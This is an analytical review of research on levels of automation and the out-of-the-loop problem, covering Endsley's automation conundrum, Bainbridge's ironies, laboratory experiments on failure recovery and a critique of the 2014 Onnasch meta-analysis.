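Besides the level of automation, a designer can change how detailed the operator's commands are, from moving the controls by hand to setting a goal. Endsley recommends that the display show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, and that it make the automation's limits obvious.

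The model includes what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

The reliability of self-driving test cars in California varied widely in 2017, according to Endsley's figures. Mercedes-Benz cars drove an average of 4.5 miles between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving or the test driver took over, while Waymo's cars averaged 5,596 miles. Someone who has to step in every few miles is constantly reminded to watch the road, but at Waymo's rate an ordinary American driver might go months without a reminder. Human drivers crash about once every 491,641 miles, so even Waymo's cars still needed a person, although most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

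The conundrum is also a problem for supporters of intermediate levels. Giving operators part of the work may keep them engaged with that part, but they can stop checking the rest once it has proved reliable. If a system became much more reliable and its operators continued to take over just as well, that would be evidence against the conundrum.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the case against watching

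Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers' own errors can be a major source of problems. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job. A company installs automation because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the computer is faster and takes more factors into account. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, but they may need the most spending on operator training.

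The strongest argument against many intermediate levels comes from one of these ironies. These levels leave the operator with little to do except monitor, which people do especially badly. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens.

Bainbridge concluded that alarms had to do this monitoring, which raised the question of who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing changes, and a busy road may hold a driver's attention for longer. If operators of real systems caught rare failures as well in their third hour as in their first few minutes, the vigilance argument would be much weaker.

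Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, extend the argument to all partial automation of tasks that people control consciously. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, people would stay in control until automation could do a whole task with perfect reliability, and designers would then go straight to full automation. Some developers of self-driving cars have also considered skipping the middle levels. Until full automation is ready, Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to help people see better. For example, part of the case for adaptive cruise control was that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. If drivers have trouble judging how fast they are closing on the car ahead, their own car could display the gap or sound a warning and leave the braking to them.

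This proposal leaves room for some intermediate levels. A car that measures the gap and warns the driver is an intermediate arrangement, as is a lane departure warning. Young and Stanton also accept automation, such as stability control in cars, for parts of a task that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability. The demand for perfect reliability is harder to defend, because waiting can also do harm. They acknowledge models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

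### Keeping the operator acting or keeping the operator watching

Much of the dispute comes from using "intermediate" for two kinds of job that Sheridan and Verplank had already distinguished in 1978. They used "shared control" for a person and a computer working on the same task at the same time, and "traded control" for the two working on it at different times, so that the person watches while the computer works.

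De Winter and colleagues apply the distinction to steering. With haptic shared control, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen, while the driver keeps steering, feels the push and can resist it. With traded control, the car steers until the driver takes over. The active-processing argument supports shared control but not traded control, and the vigilance argument counts mainly against traded control, so someone could accept both.

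A 2011 review found that shared control improved driving performance only slightly over manual control. Supporters reply that its purpose is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's mistakes. After debating the question in front of students for ten years, de Winter and colleagues came to favour shared control in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. This is more an informed judgement than an experimental finding, because they knew of only a few experiments that had compared the two directly.

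It is harder to say whether decision aids keep operators in the loop. An operator who approves a computer's suggestions has to act each time, but can do so with as little thought as someone copying numbers into a log. Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly and with less coordination than people who work out their own actions, and to get no practice at thinking for themselves. In one study Bainbridge mentions, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

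A useful test of any level of automation is whether operators could do their part correctly without knowing what is going on. Nobody can steer a car for long without that knowledge, but when a system's suggestions are nearly always right, an operator who approves them blindly will be too.

### Trade-offs and expected cost

Another argument against intermediate levels rests on the routine-failure trade-off rather than on vigilance. Wickens defends this trade-off as a guide to design. Operators with less to do turn some of their attention to other things, so each increase in automation somewhat worsens their performance when the automation fails. Researchers have pooled experiments to look for a counterexample, which would be a level that improves routine performance without harming performance during failures.

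Even if no level is free, an intermediate level could still be the best one available. That depends on how much each step costs and how much it gains. In 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed weighing the benefit of automation when it works against the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. For each level, this can be written as:

Net value per hour = B − p × q × L

B is the hourly benefit of functioning automation over manual work, p is the chance of a failure in any hour, q is the chance that the operator mishandles a failure, and L is the loss from a mishandled failure. Manual work has a net value of zero.

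The numbers in this example are invented. A mishandled failure loses 10,000 points. High automation gains 10 points an hour, but its operators mishandle 40% of failures, so each failure loses 4,000 points on average. One intermediate level, which keeps the operator acting, gains 6 points an hour, and its operators mishandle 10% of failures, an average loss of 1,000 points per failure. Another intermediate level also gains 6 points an hour but leaves the operator watching, and its operators mishandle 35% of failures. The table shows the net value per hour.

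| One failure in every | Manual | Middle level, operator acts | Middle level, operator watches | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 500 hours | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 100 hours | 0 | −4 | −29 | −30 |

The level that keeps the operator acting is the best choice when failures happen between once every 750 hours and once every 167 hours, approximately. High automation is better when failures are rarer, because its extra benefit outweighs the occasional disaster, and manual work is better when they are more frequent.

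The level that leaves the operator watching is never the best choice, whatever the failure rate. Moving up to it from manual work gains 6 points an hour but adds 3,500 points to the loss from each failure. Moving from there to high automation gains another 4 points an hour and adds only 500 points to that loss. A designer who accepts the larger loss from the first move might as well make the second, and one who finds it too large should stay with manual work. This result illustrates the "no safe middle" position, and it depends on operators losing most of their ability to take over at the first step.

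The same formula shows why the automation conundrum does not necessarily make better automation more dangerous. Suppose an upgrade to the highly automated system reduces failures from one every 500 hours to one every 5,000, but operators become so inattentive that they mishandle 80% of failures instead of 40%. The expected loss still falls from 8 points an hour to 1.6, because failures become ten times rarer while the share that operators mishandle only doubles.

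Designers rarely have such numbers. They may not know how often a new system will fail, and operators who expect a failure during a test may handle it better than they would at work. An average also does not show how bad the worst case is. For some processes, no division of the work would help. Bainbridge argued that if a failure can develop within seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic. She added that if reliable automation is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

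### Objections to dividing up the work

The arguments so far compare ways of dividing a task between a person and a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, think this is the wrong comparison. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) A designer who divides the work in advance has to assume that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. In practice, automation changes the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods conclude that asking who does what cannot lead to progress, and that designers should instead ask how to make people and automation work well together.

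Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a case from heart surgery in which anaesthetic teams received new patient-monitoring equipment. Before each operation, staff had to plug in cables, label each channel, zero the sensors, and assign the channels to a particular window on the screen so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The equipment gave them a new task that no scale of automation levels would have predicted.

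De Winter and Dodou reply that theories about people and machines complementing each other are hard to test and give no basis for deciding whether to automate a given function. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether the car or the driver brakes. Supporters of intermediate levels also do not assume simple substitution, since they mainly argue that automating one part of a task changes how well people do the rest. The objection is stronger against general predictions about levels, because if people adapt differently in each workplace, a level that works well in one may work badly in another. Evidence that the same division of work had similar effects across many workplaces would count against Dekker and Woods.

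Woods also proposed an alternative with Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson. Their paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), separates two meanings of autonomy: how well a machine can manage by itself, and how free it is to act without outside control. A machine with more freedom than ability is over-trusted. NASA's early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Even when freedom and ability match, people can have trouble working with a machine they do not understand. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore want designers to plan for interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a task. Each has to be able to observe and predict what the other is doing, and the machine has to respond when a person redirects it.

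These requirements are sensible, but they apply at every level, so they do not help designers choose a level. A car that steers itself and a car that shares the steering with the driver could both meet them. Researchers could test whether the division of work itself matters by giving both cars equally informative displays and comparing how well drivers take over. If drivers did equally well in both, designers would have good reason to focus less on levels and more on coordination.

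### Norman's case for better feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames inadequate feedback rather than too much automation. Norman imagines an airline captain who hands control to either the autopilot or the first officer. If the plane starts pulling to one side, the autopilot silently corrects for it. A first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the cause. Since the captain has stopped flying in both cases, Norman concludes that the lack of feedback is at fault.

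In 1987 an airline crew voluntarily reported a similar incident. Fuel was leaking from one wing, and the autopilot kept the plane level by gradually turning the control wheel. Nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading. The captain then asked the first officer to switch off the autopilot, and the plane began to roll. The second officer's remark supports Norman's view that conversation keeps a crew informed. But the incident also supports the argument for keeping operators actively involved, because a pilot flying by hand would have felt the imbalance as it grew.

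Norman also cites a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. The first officer of a commuter plane told the captain that their approach was too low, and got no answer. The captain, who also ran the airline, seldom answered such calls, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the planes hit the ground. These cases show that people can fall out of the loop without automation, but they do not rule out automation as a separate cause.

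Norman also argued against the middle ground. The automation of the time had what Norman called an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over routine work but too little to handle every abnormality or discuss problems as a colleague would. Norman's remedy was to make it either less intelligent or more so. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build automation that kept people informed without irritating them. It would be easy to program an autopilot to report one known problem, such as a growing imbalance, but the next problem would be different.

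Operators also have to notice the information. The fuel-leak crew could have seen the turned wheel. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed it, despite having read the report of the original incident. Bainbridge had already warned that operators will not watch a screen if the automation hardly ever fails, and that a display so clear it needs no thought might teach them less about the process. If operators with excellent feedback still performed worse when taking over from higher levels of automation, feedback could not be the whole explanation. Researchers have since tested more transparent displays with professional operators in simulators.

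## Laboratory experiments that compare fixed levels

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether intermediate levels keep people in the loop by having people do the same task at different levels of automation and then making the automation fail. If intermediate levels help, people who kept part of the work should know more about the situation and take over better. The results depend a good deal on which part they kept.

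### The navigation experiment of 1995

An experiment by Endsley and Kiris provided the founding evidence for intermediate levels. People made navigation decisions at one of the five levels on Endsley's 1987 scale, which runs from deciding unaided to leaving everything to an expert system. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

People who had been using the system now took longer to decide. They had lost comprehension rather than perception, in that they could still report the facts in front of them but were less able to say what those facts meant.

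*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the biggest slowdown in the group that approved the system's decisions, the middle of five levels. People who could only veto the system, or had no say at all, slowed down less even though they had less to do. Passivity may explain why approving was worse than deciding, but it doesn't explain why approving was also worse than these more automated levels.

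The experiment is good evidence that people who hand over a decision are slower when they have to take it back, but it only weakly supports the claim that intermediate levels of automation are safest. The link between low awareness and slow decisions is also only a correlation, and someone who had stopped paying attention would probably do badly on both.

### Ten levels on one task

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of the scale they had built from four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and people earned points by eliminating them before they arrived. Nobody could eliminate every box, and a half-eliminated box earned nothing, so people had to plan which to eliminate.

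In the experiment reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), thirty university students each did four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation stopped three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions. Each of the ten levels of automation therefore had an average of six trials of each kind, which is very few for ranking them.

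While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, called action support and batch processing. At these levels the students made all the plans, and the computer either helped carry them out or carried them out alone. Students dealt with fewer boxes at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where student and computer both generated strategies. Whether the student or the computer selected the strategy made little difference to performance.

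Students did worse when they had help with planning, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that having to generate strategies overloaded them. That can't be the whole explanation, because students at levels 2 and 3 generated every strategy themselves and did better. Perhaps the extra burden on the students who had help was comparing the computer's ideas with their own, as in the study of a computer aid that Bainbridge mentions. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides from 2000, uses decision support systems as the example of automation that hinders people in this way.

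The harm also depends on which outcome is measured. The fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8, and the most when students worked entirely by hand. Level 8 is one of the levels with shared planning.

The awareness results are harder to reconcile with the argument for keeping people active. The level of automation had no significant effect on perception or projection, but it did affect comprehension, which here meant understanding which boxes had priority and how far the work had progressed. Comprehension was better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer chose the strategy or helped choose it. Level 10 is full automation, so students who only watched understood the task better than those who performed it entirely by hand.

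Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload. Students who had to select strategies as well as monitor and plan had less time to look at the boxes, and students also rated their workload lower when the computer did the selecting. In this task, being busy apparently reduced awareness more than actively processing the information increased it. The trials lasted only ten minutes, though, and the students at level 10 might well have stopped looking after an hour of watching.

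Recovery from failures followed a different pattern. Students who had been carrying out the actions themselves took over faster and dealt with more boxes by hand. Students did worst after levels 3 and 8, where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to eliminate. Kaber and Endsley think these students were focused on future boxes and so overlooked what was happening at the moment, including the computer's failure. Endsley's slides describe them as the most out of the loop.

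Level 3 is near the bottom of the scale and level 8 near the top, so a designer could not have predicted this from the level number. A freeze probe would not have helped either, since level 8 was among the best levels for comprehension but among the worst for recovery. This may be because the questions were about the boxes, and a student could know the priority of every box on the screen without noticing that the computer had stopped eliminating them.

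Action support was probably the best level overall. Students using it performed much better than under manual control while the automation worked, and they recovered faster after it failed than students who queued boxes in advance. But their comprehension was no better than that of manual operators, so greater awareness cannot explain these advantages.

### Keeping hold of the skill

In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested five levels of automation with a simulated robot that handled nuclear materials. People coped best with failures after working at the lower intermediate levels. Like the levels that helped in the experiment with boxes, these were closer to assisted manual work than to supervision.

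Manzey and colleagues examined more closely which abilities people keep. They trained 56 engineering students in one session of four and a half hours to run a simulated space capsule's life-support system. The system normally ran by itself. When one of nine possible faults occurred, the student had to diagnose it, order the right repair, and control the oxygen and pressure by hand during the minute the repair took. As small side tasks, students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon whenever it appeared.

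On the second day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone did the first and last blocks by hand. In the middle three blocks, one group of 14 continued by hand, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault. Another also listed what to do about it. The most automated aid did both and carried out the actions once the student had approved them.

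All three aids raised correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the students working by hand. The table gives the results that differed more and shows what happened when the aid made a mistake.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
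| Diagnosed and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed, recommended and acted after approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid kept the oxygen in range for longer because it was the only one that helped to control it. All three groups got the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated aid accepted them sooner and so ordered repairs faster. Their workload ratings also fell the most, and rose the most when they had to go back to manual work.

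In the last block, students who had used either of the simpler aids controlled the capsule by hand considerably better than in the first block. Students who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than in the first block. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and they pooled the two simpler aids to test it, but it fits the earlier experiments, in which people also did worse at the task the machine had been doing for them.

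Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. All the groups with aids got faster at it by the last block, probably because checking the aid's diagnoses gave them practice. This supports a narrow case for intermediate levels, that people keep the skills they go on using, but it is not evidence that staying busy with one part of a job keeps people good at the rest.

### Following wrong advice

The wrong diagnosis in the table came at the end of the fourth block, after the aid had been right 18 times in a row. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

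The kind of aid made no significant difference. With groups of 14, the gap between the best and the worst was only two people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. There is also reason to expect little difference, because the aids all automated diagnosis to the same extent, and diagnosis is what went wrong. Controlling the oxygen by hand gave students no particular help in noticing that the computer had misidentified a fault.

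Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students looked at the numbers without taking them in. If so, operators who are required to check the automation before approving its decisions could make every check and still miss errors.

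The level of automation did affect checking in one respect. For the most complicated faults, a full check required adjusting the system to see how it responded. Students with the most automated aid skipped more of these tests than the others, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of adjusting anything.

Results from other experiments on wrong advice conflict on the effect of the level of automation. In a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, discussed by Manzey and colleagues, people made military command decisions with either an aid that organised information or one of three levels of decision aid. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best option.

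In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found something closer to the opposite with an earlier version of the space capsule. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it did better after a complete failure than people whose aid only recommended actions, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They may have checked more because the veto aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so they had nothing to gain by hurrying. In the later experiment, the aid acted as soon as students approved, and students with the most automated aid spent less time checking. Whether the person can speed things up by clicking may matter as much as the level of automation.

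### Leaving the last step to the pilot

Automation often takes over one task while the person keeps several others. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied this arrangement with 12 pilots who had from just under 100 to 5,500 flying hours. In a simulator, they followed a flight path by hand, reset any of nine lights and gauges that went wrong, and attacked ground targets.

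Only the attacks were automated. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target, chose a weapon and fired it. Under partial automation, the pilot fired the weapon and the computer did the rest. Each automated trial lasted six minutes and came between four-minute manual trials.

Pilots responded to a faulty light or gauge in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation, but they followed the flight path more accurately under full automation. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and response times under either form of automation did not differ significantly from those under manual work. Hancock had expected pilots to find full automation more demanding, because they were responsible for weapons they did not control, but their workload ratings showed no difference.

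Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of firing. The half-second advantage is weak support for this, and Hancock acknowledges that it is hard to weigh against the better flying under full automation. To make sure the pilots kept watching during the fully automated trial, Hancock told them beforehand that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Keeping count may have slowed them down, which could also explain the advantage.

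The experiment provides little evidence about failures. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, but pilots noticed nearly every time, so there were hardly any misses to compare. Hancock did not measure situation awareness. There may be good moral or legal reasons to leave the decision to fire with a person, regardless of how quickly that person resets a gauge.

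### When the simpler aid is the one that fails

If the routine-failure trade-off holds, people should cope better when a less automated aid fails, because they have been doing more of the work. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* reports an experiment at Texas Tech University that supports this. When the automation was unreliable, people using higher levels of automation took longer to detect an approaching collision than people whose automation only helped to gather information. Lower awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations statistically accounted for the delay.

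Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, got a very different result at the University of Western Australia. They gave 192 people a simulated sector to control, with one or both of two aids. The simpler aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the more automated aid resolved them itself. Each person experienced a single failure.

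The table shows how often people missed the failure, compared with those who had only the more automated aid.

| Aids in use | What failed | Change in misses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | −8 |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | +15 |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | +42 |

When the highlighting kept working, people with both aids also noticed the more automated aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only that aid, because a highlighted pair of aircraft that nobody had separated was an obvious clue. So a less automated aid can be a good safeguard for a more automated one.

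The last row counts against the idea that lower levels of automation are safer. Highlighting a conflict is less automation than resolving it, by any definition of degree of automation. People with only the highlighting still had to judge each highlighted pair and resolve every conflict, so they were more involved in the task. Yet they were much more likely to miss the failure. In both groups, the conflict they had to find appeared as two converging, unmarked aircraft.

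Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look. People who do this stop searching the rest of the screen, so a conflict without a highlight looks like safe traffic. If they are right, it matters most whether the aid does the searching. This would also explain the Texas result, if the simplest automation there gave people information about the aircraft but left them to find the collisions.

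Workload may have contributed. People with only the highlighting missed more than people with both aids, even when both aids failed. The highlighting-only group had been resolving every conflict by hand, which left less time to search. This explanation is only a guess, but the busier students in the ten-level experiment also understood less.

The gap might shrink if people experienced more failures. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, similar aids each missed six conflicts instead of one, so students with the highlighting had several chances to learn that they needed to search for themselves.

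The table can also help a designer who already has the more automated aid decide when to add the highlighting. When the other aid fails, the highlighting cuts misses by 8 points if it still works and adds 15 points if it fails too. If those figures held elsewhere, adding it would reduce misses as long as it failed in less than about 35% of the other aid's failures. Aids that use the same radar tracks and predictions could easily fail together more often than that.

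### What students and scripted failures can show

When experimenters assign people to levels of automation at random and give them all the same task, a difference between the groups is probably due to the automation. Records of real operators rarely support that conclusion, because the systems, the people and the conditions all vary together. A single good experiment is also enough to refute a general rule. The Australian result shows that people do not always catch the failures of simpler aids more easily, even if they do in other tasks.

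Drawing recommendations for a control room from these experiments is much harder. Students have no long-practised manual skill to lose. Those who did worse at controlling the space capsule after using the most automated aid had missed two hours of practice at a skill they had learned the day before. A plant operator with ten years' experience might forget far less, or might have grown used to far more reliable automation and check it less. The box task is also very different from any real job, so its exact ranking of ten levels is hard to apply.

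Short sessions leave out some of the processes thought to cause the out-of-the-loop problem. Vigilance declines over about half an hour, so trials of six or ten minutes probably favour the levels that leave people monitoring the automation. The space capsule experiment, with three consecutive 40-minute blocks, is a better test, but none of the experiments lasted long enough for skills to decay.

How experimenters schedule failures matters at least as much. In the ten-level experiment, the automation was out of action for three of the ten minutes in each trial that tested failures, so participants were unlikely to forget that it could fail. *Level of automation and failure frequency effects on simulated lunar lander performance* (2014) reports that people who met more failures diagnosed them more accurately at every level, and that the level itself made no significant difference. In a second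 experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure affected people more strongly than experiencing correct advice.

Repeated failures therefore probably make people look better at catching failures than they would be at work. It is less clear whether they also hide differences between levels. The researcher in what appears to be the Texas experiment told General Aviation News (2009) that she had expected one failure to make people more cautious, so she gave them another. Those at the higher levels still had lower awareness and were slower to detect the second failure.

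Bowden and colleagues gave each person one unexpected failure, which is closer to what an operator of reliable automation would face. This yields only one observation per person, so the experiment needed 192 people. Most of the other experiments were far too small to measure rare misses at several levels of automation, so researchers have tried pooling results across experiments.

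## What the pooled experiments show

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degree of automation, including the navigation, box and space capsule experiments. They wanted to test whether the routine-failure trade-off holds in general, and pooling results can reveal a pattern that each study is too small to show. The meta-analysis remains central to the case for the trade-off, and Wickens (2021) still presented it as the supporting data in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*.

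### From 18 experiments to one number

The experiments were hard to combine because some measured how many seconds people took to diagnose a fault, others measured the accuracy of military decisions, and few reported how large their effects were. Onnasch and colleagues therefore converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same versions on each outcome, treating two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

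Onnasch and colleagues measured failure performance only after complete breakdowns, when people had to do the task by hand. They counted it as a loss of situation awareness if people followed wrong advice or missed a problem because the automation had not pointed it out, and they treated low scores on freeze probes and questionnaires the same way.

For each experiment and outcome, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares the versions two at a time. A pair agrees if the version with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome, and disagrees if it ranks lower. When no two versions have the same degree of automation, the formula is:

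tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on the outcome)

Tau is +1 if the outcome rises at every step up in automation and −1 if it falls at every step.

Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and only the most automated one improves performance. Of the three pairs, two agree because the most automated version beats each of the others, and the third is a tie. Tau is therefore 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.816. This value appears four times in the paper's results, twice with a minus sign. One of the negative values is for failure performance in the space capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students got better at controlling the capsule by hand unless they had used the most automated aid.

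Finally, Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, giving a small experiment the same weight as a large one. They tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

### How strong the trade-off looks

The table gives the averages. The p-values are one-tailed, so only results in the predicted direction count as evidence. The last column shows them recalculated from the test statistics in the paper.

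| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | p in the paper | p recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and got worse in only one. One would expect this, since designers build automation to improve routine performance.

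The evidence on failure performance is much thinner. Failure performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that more automation helps, gives p = 0.06. That is probably the fairer test, because Lorenz and colleagues had already found that people recovered better from a failure after using a more automated aid. Still, in all but one of the experiments that measured both kinds of performance, tau was higher for routine performance than for failure performance. In the remaining experiment, both were zero.

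The workload result is weaker than the paper suggests, because its p-value should be about twice as large. But the paper may also contain a sign error that understates the effect. It gives a tau of +0.80 for workload in the box experiment, which means that students found higher levels of automation more demanding. Kaber and Endsley, however, reported that students rated their workload lower when the computer selected the strategy. If the sign is wrong, the average is −0.38 instead of −0.24, and the evidence that automation reduces workload is fairly good.

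Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The average effect is borderline even on a one-tailed test, and it partly reflects results that do not show a steady decline. The space capsule experiment has a tau of −0.707 for awareness. With four groups, tau has this value if the group working by hand does best and the three groups with aids tie (three disagreeing pairs give −3/√(6 × 3)). The results for the wrong diagnosis had exactly this pattern. This is evidence that having any aid can mislead people, but not that a more automated aid misleads them more.

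### Problems with the method

Tau measures how consistently an outcome changes, but not by how much. It is −1 whether operators take control two seconds or two minutes later at each higher level of automation, as long as the differences are statistically significant. A designer who wants to weigh the benefit of automation against the harm from failures, as Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed, therefore can't use a tau of −0.34 in the calculation.

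The 2014 ranks also depend on which results were statistically significant, and specialists in meta-analysis now advise against counting significant results. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A small study can miss a large effect, a big study can detect a trivial one, and two almost identical results can fall on either side of the cutoff. The paper criticises a different review that relied on the same cutoff. Most experiments on levels of automation are small, so many of the ties in the 2014 ranks probably hide real differences. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some trends for this reason.

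Significance tests do not always produce a usable ranking, either. In an experiment with three levels of automation, the highest may differ significantly from the lowest while the middle differs from neither. The middle level then ties with both of the others, even though they do not tie with each other.

Another problem is that the box experiment compared versions that the rules for degree of automation cannot rank, although according to the paper none of the 18 experiments did. Moving from batch processing to shared control adds automation at one stage and removes it at another, so the taus for that experiment depend on an order that the rules do not determine.

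The significance tests assume that the experiments are independent, but they are not entirely so. Of the nine with data on failure performance, Endsley or Kaber worked on four, and at least three others used versions of the same space capsule simulation. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the type of display changed the trade-off, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed such an effect.

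### Does the danger start when automation chooses the action?

Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation goes beyond analysing information to choosing actions. They attributed this to the loss of the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given.

Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. For these six, the paper reports a mean tau of −0.90 for failure performance, compared with −0.34 for all the experiments. For routine performance it reports +0.68, compared with +0.51, although the individual values in its table average +0.74.

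Only two of the six experiments have data on failure performance. The space capsule experiment has a value of −0.816, and a 2011 experiment on sleep loss by Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey has a value of −1. They average −0.91, so the paper's −0.90 must come from these two alone. The same three researchers ran both experiments using the same simulation, and a total of 74 engineering students used an aid.

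Neither experiment shows a drop at the boundary itself. The sleep-loss experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also planned the response and carried it out once the student approved. It included no level in between, so the harm could have come from automating the choice of action or from automating its execution.

The space capsule experiment included the missing step, an aid that recommended actions but left students to carry them out. Manual control got worse only in the group whose aid also carried out the actions. If these results show a boundary at all, it lies one stage later than the one proposed in the paper.

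These two experiments also account for much of the overall trade-off. Without them, the mean tau for failure performance shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17, which could easily be chance (one-tailed p = 0.14). Removing the most favourable results weakens almost any average, so this does not refute the trade-off, but it does show that the evidence for a general rule depends heavily on one simulation.

Experiments on wrong advice, which the −0.90 does not cover, are better evidence for the boundary. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that made recommendations. Many followed its advice even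 though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

Rovira and colleagues got a similar result with military decisions. But in the Australian air traffic experiment, people were much more likely to miss a failure when the aid only highlighted conflicts than when it resolved them. So automating the choice of action may well make bad advice more dangerous, but it does not reliably predict whether people will notice that the automation has missed something.

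### Why the average cannot rule out a safe middle

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that every increase in automation seems to raise the risk of poor performance after a failure. If so, no level improves routine performance for free, and they doubted any simple recipe such as "medium DOAs are best" (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their averages cannot establish this, because tau picks up an overall trend without showing where on the scale the change happens. Here is what it gives for some possible results with three levels of automation:

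| Failure performance as automation increases | Tau |
|---|---|
| Falls at every step | −1 |
| Falls only at the highest level | −0.816 |
| Falls at the middle level, then stays the same | −0.816 |
| Best at the middle level, equal at the other two | 0 |
| Worst at the middle level, equal at the other two | 0 |
| Equal at all three levels | 0 |

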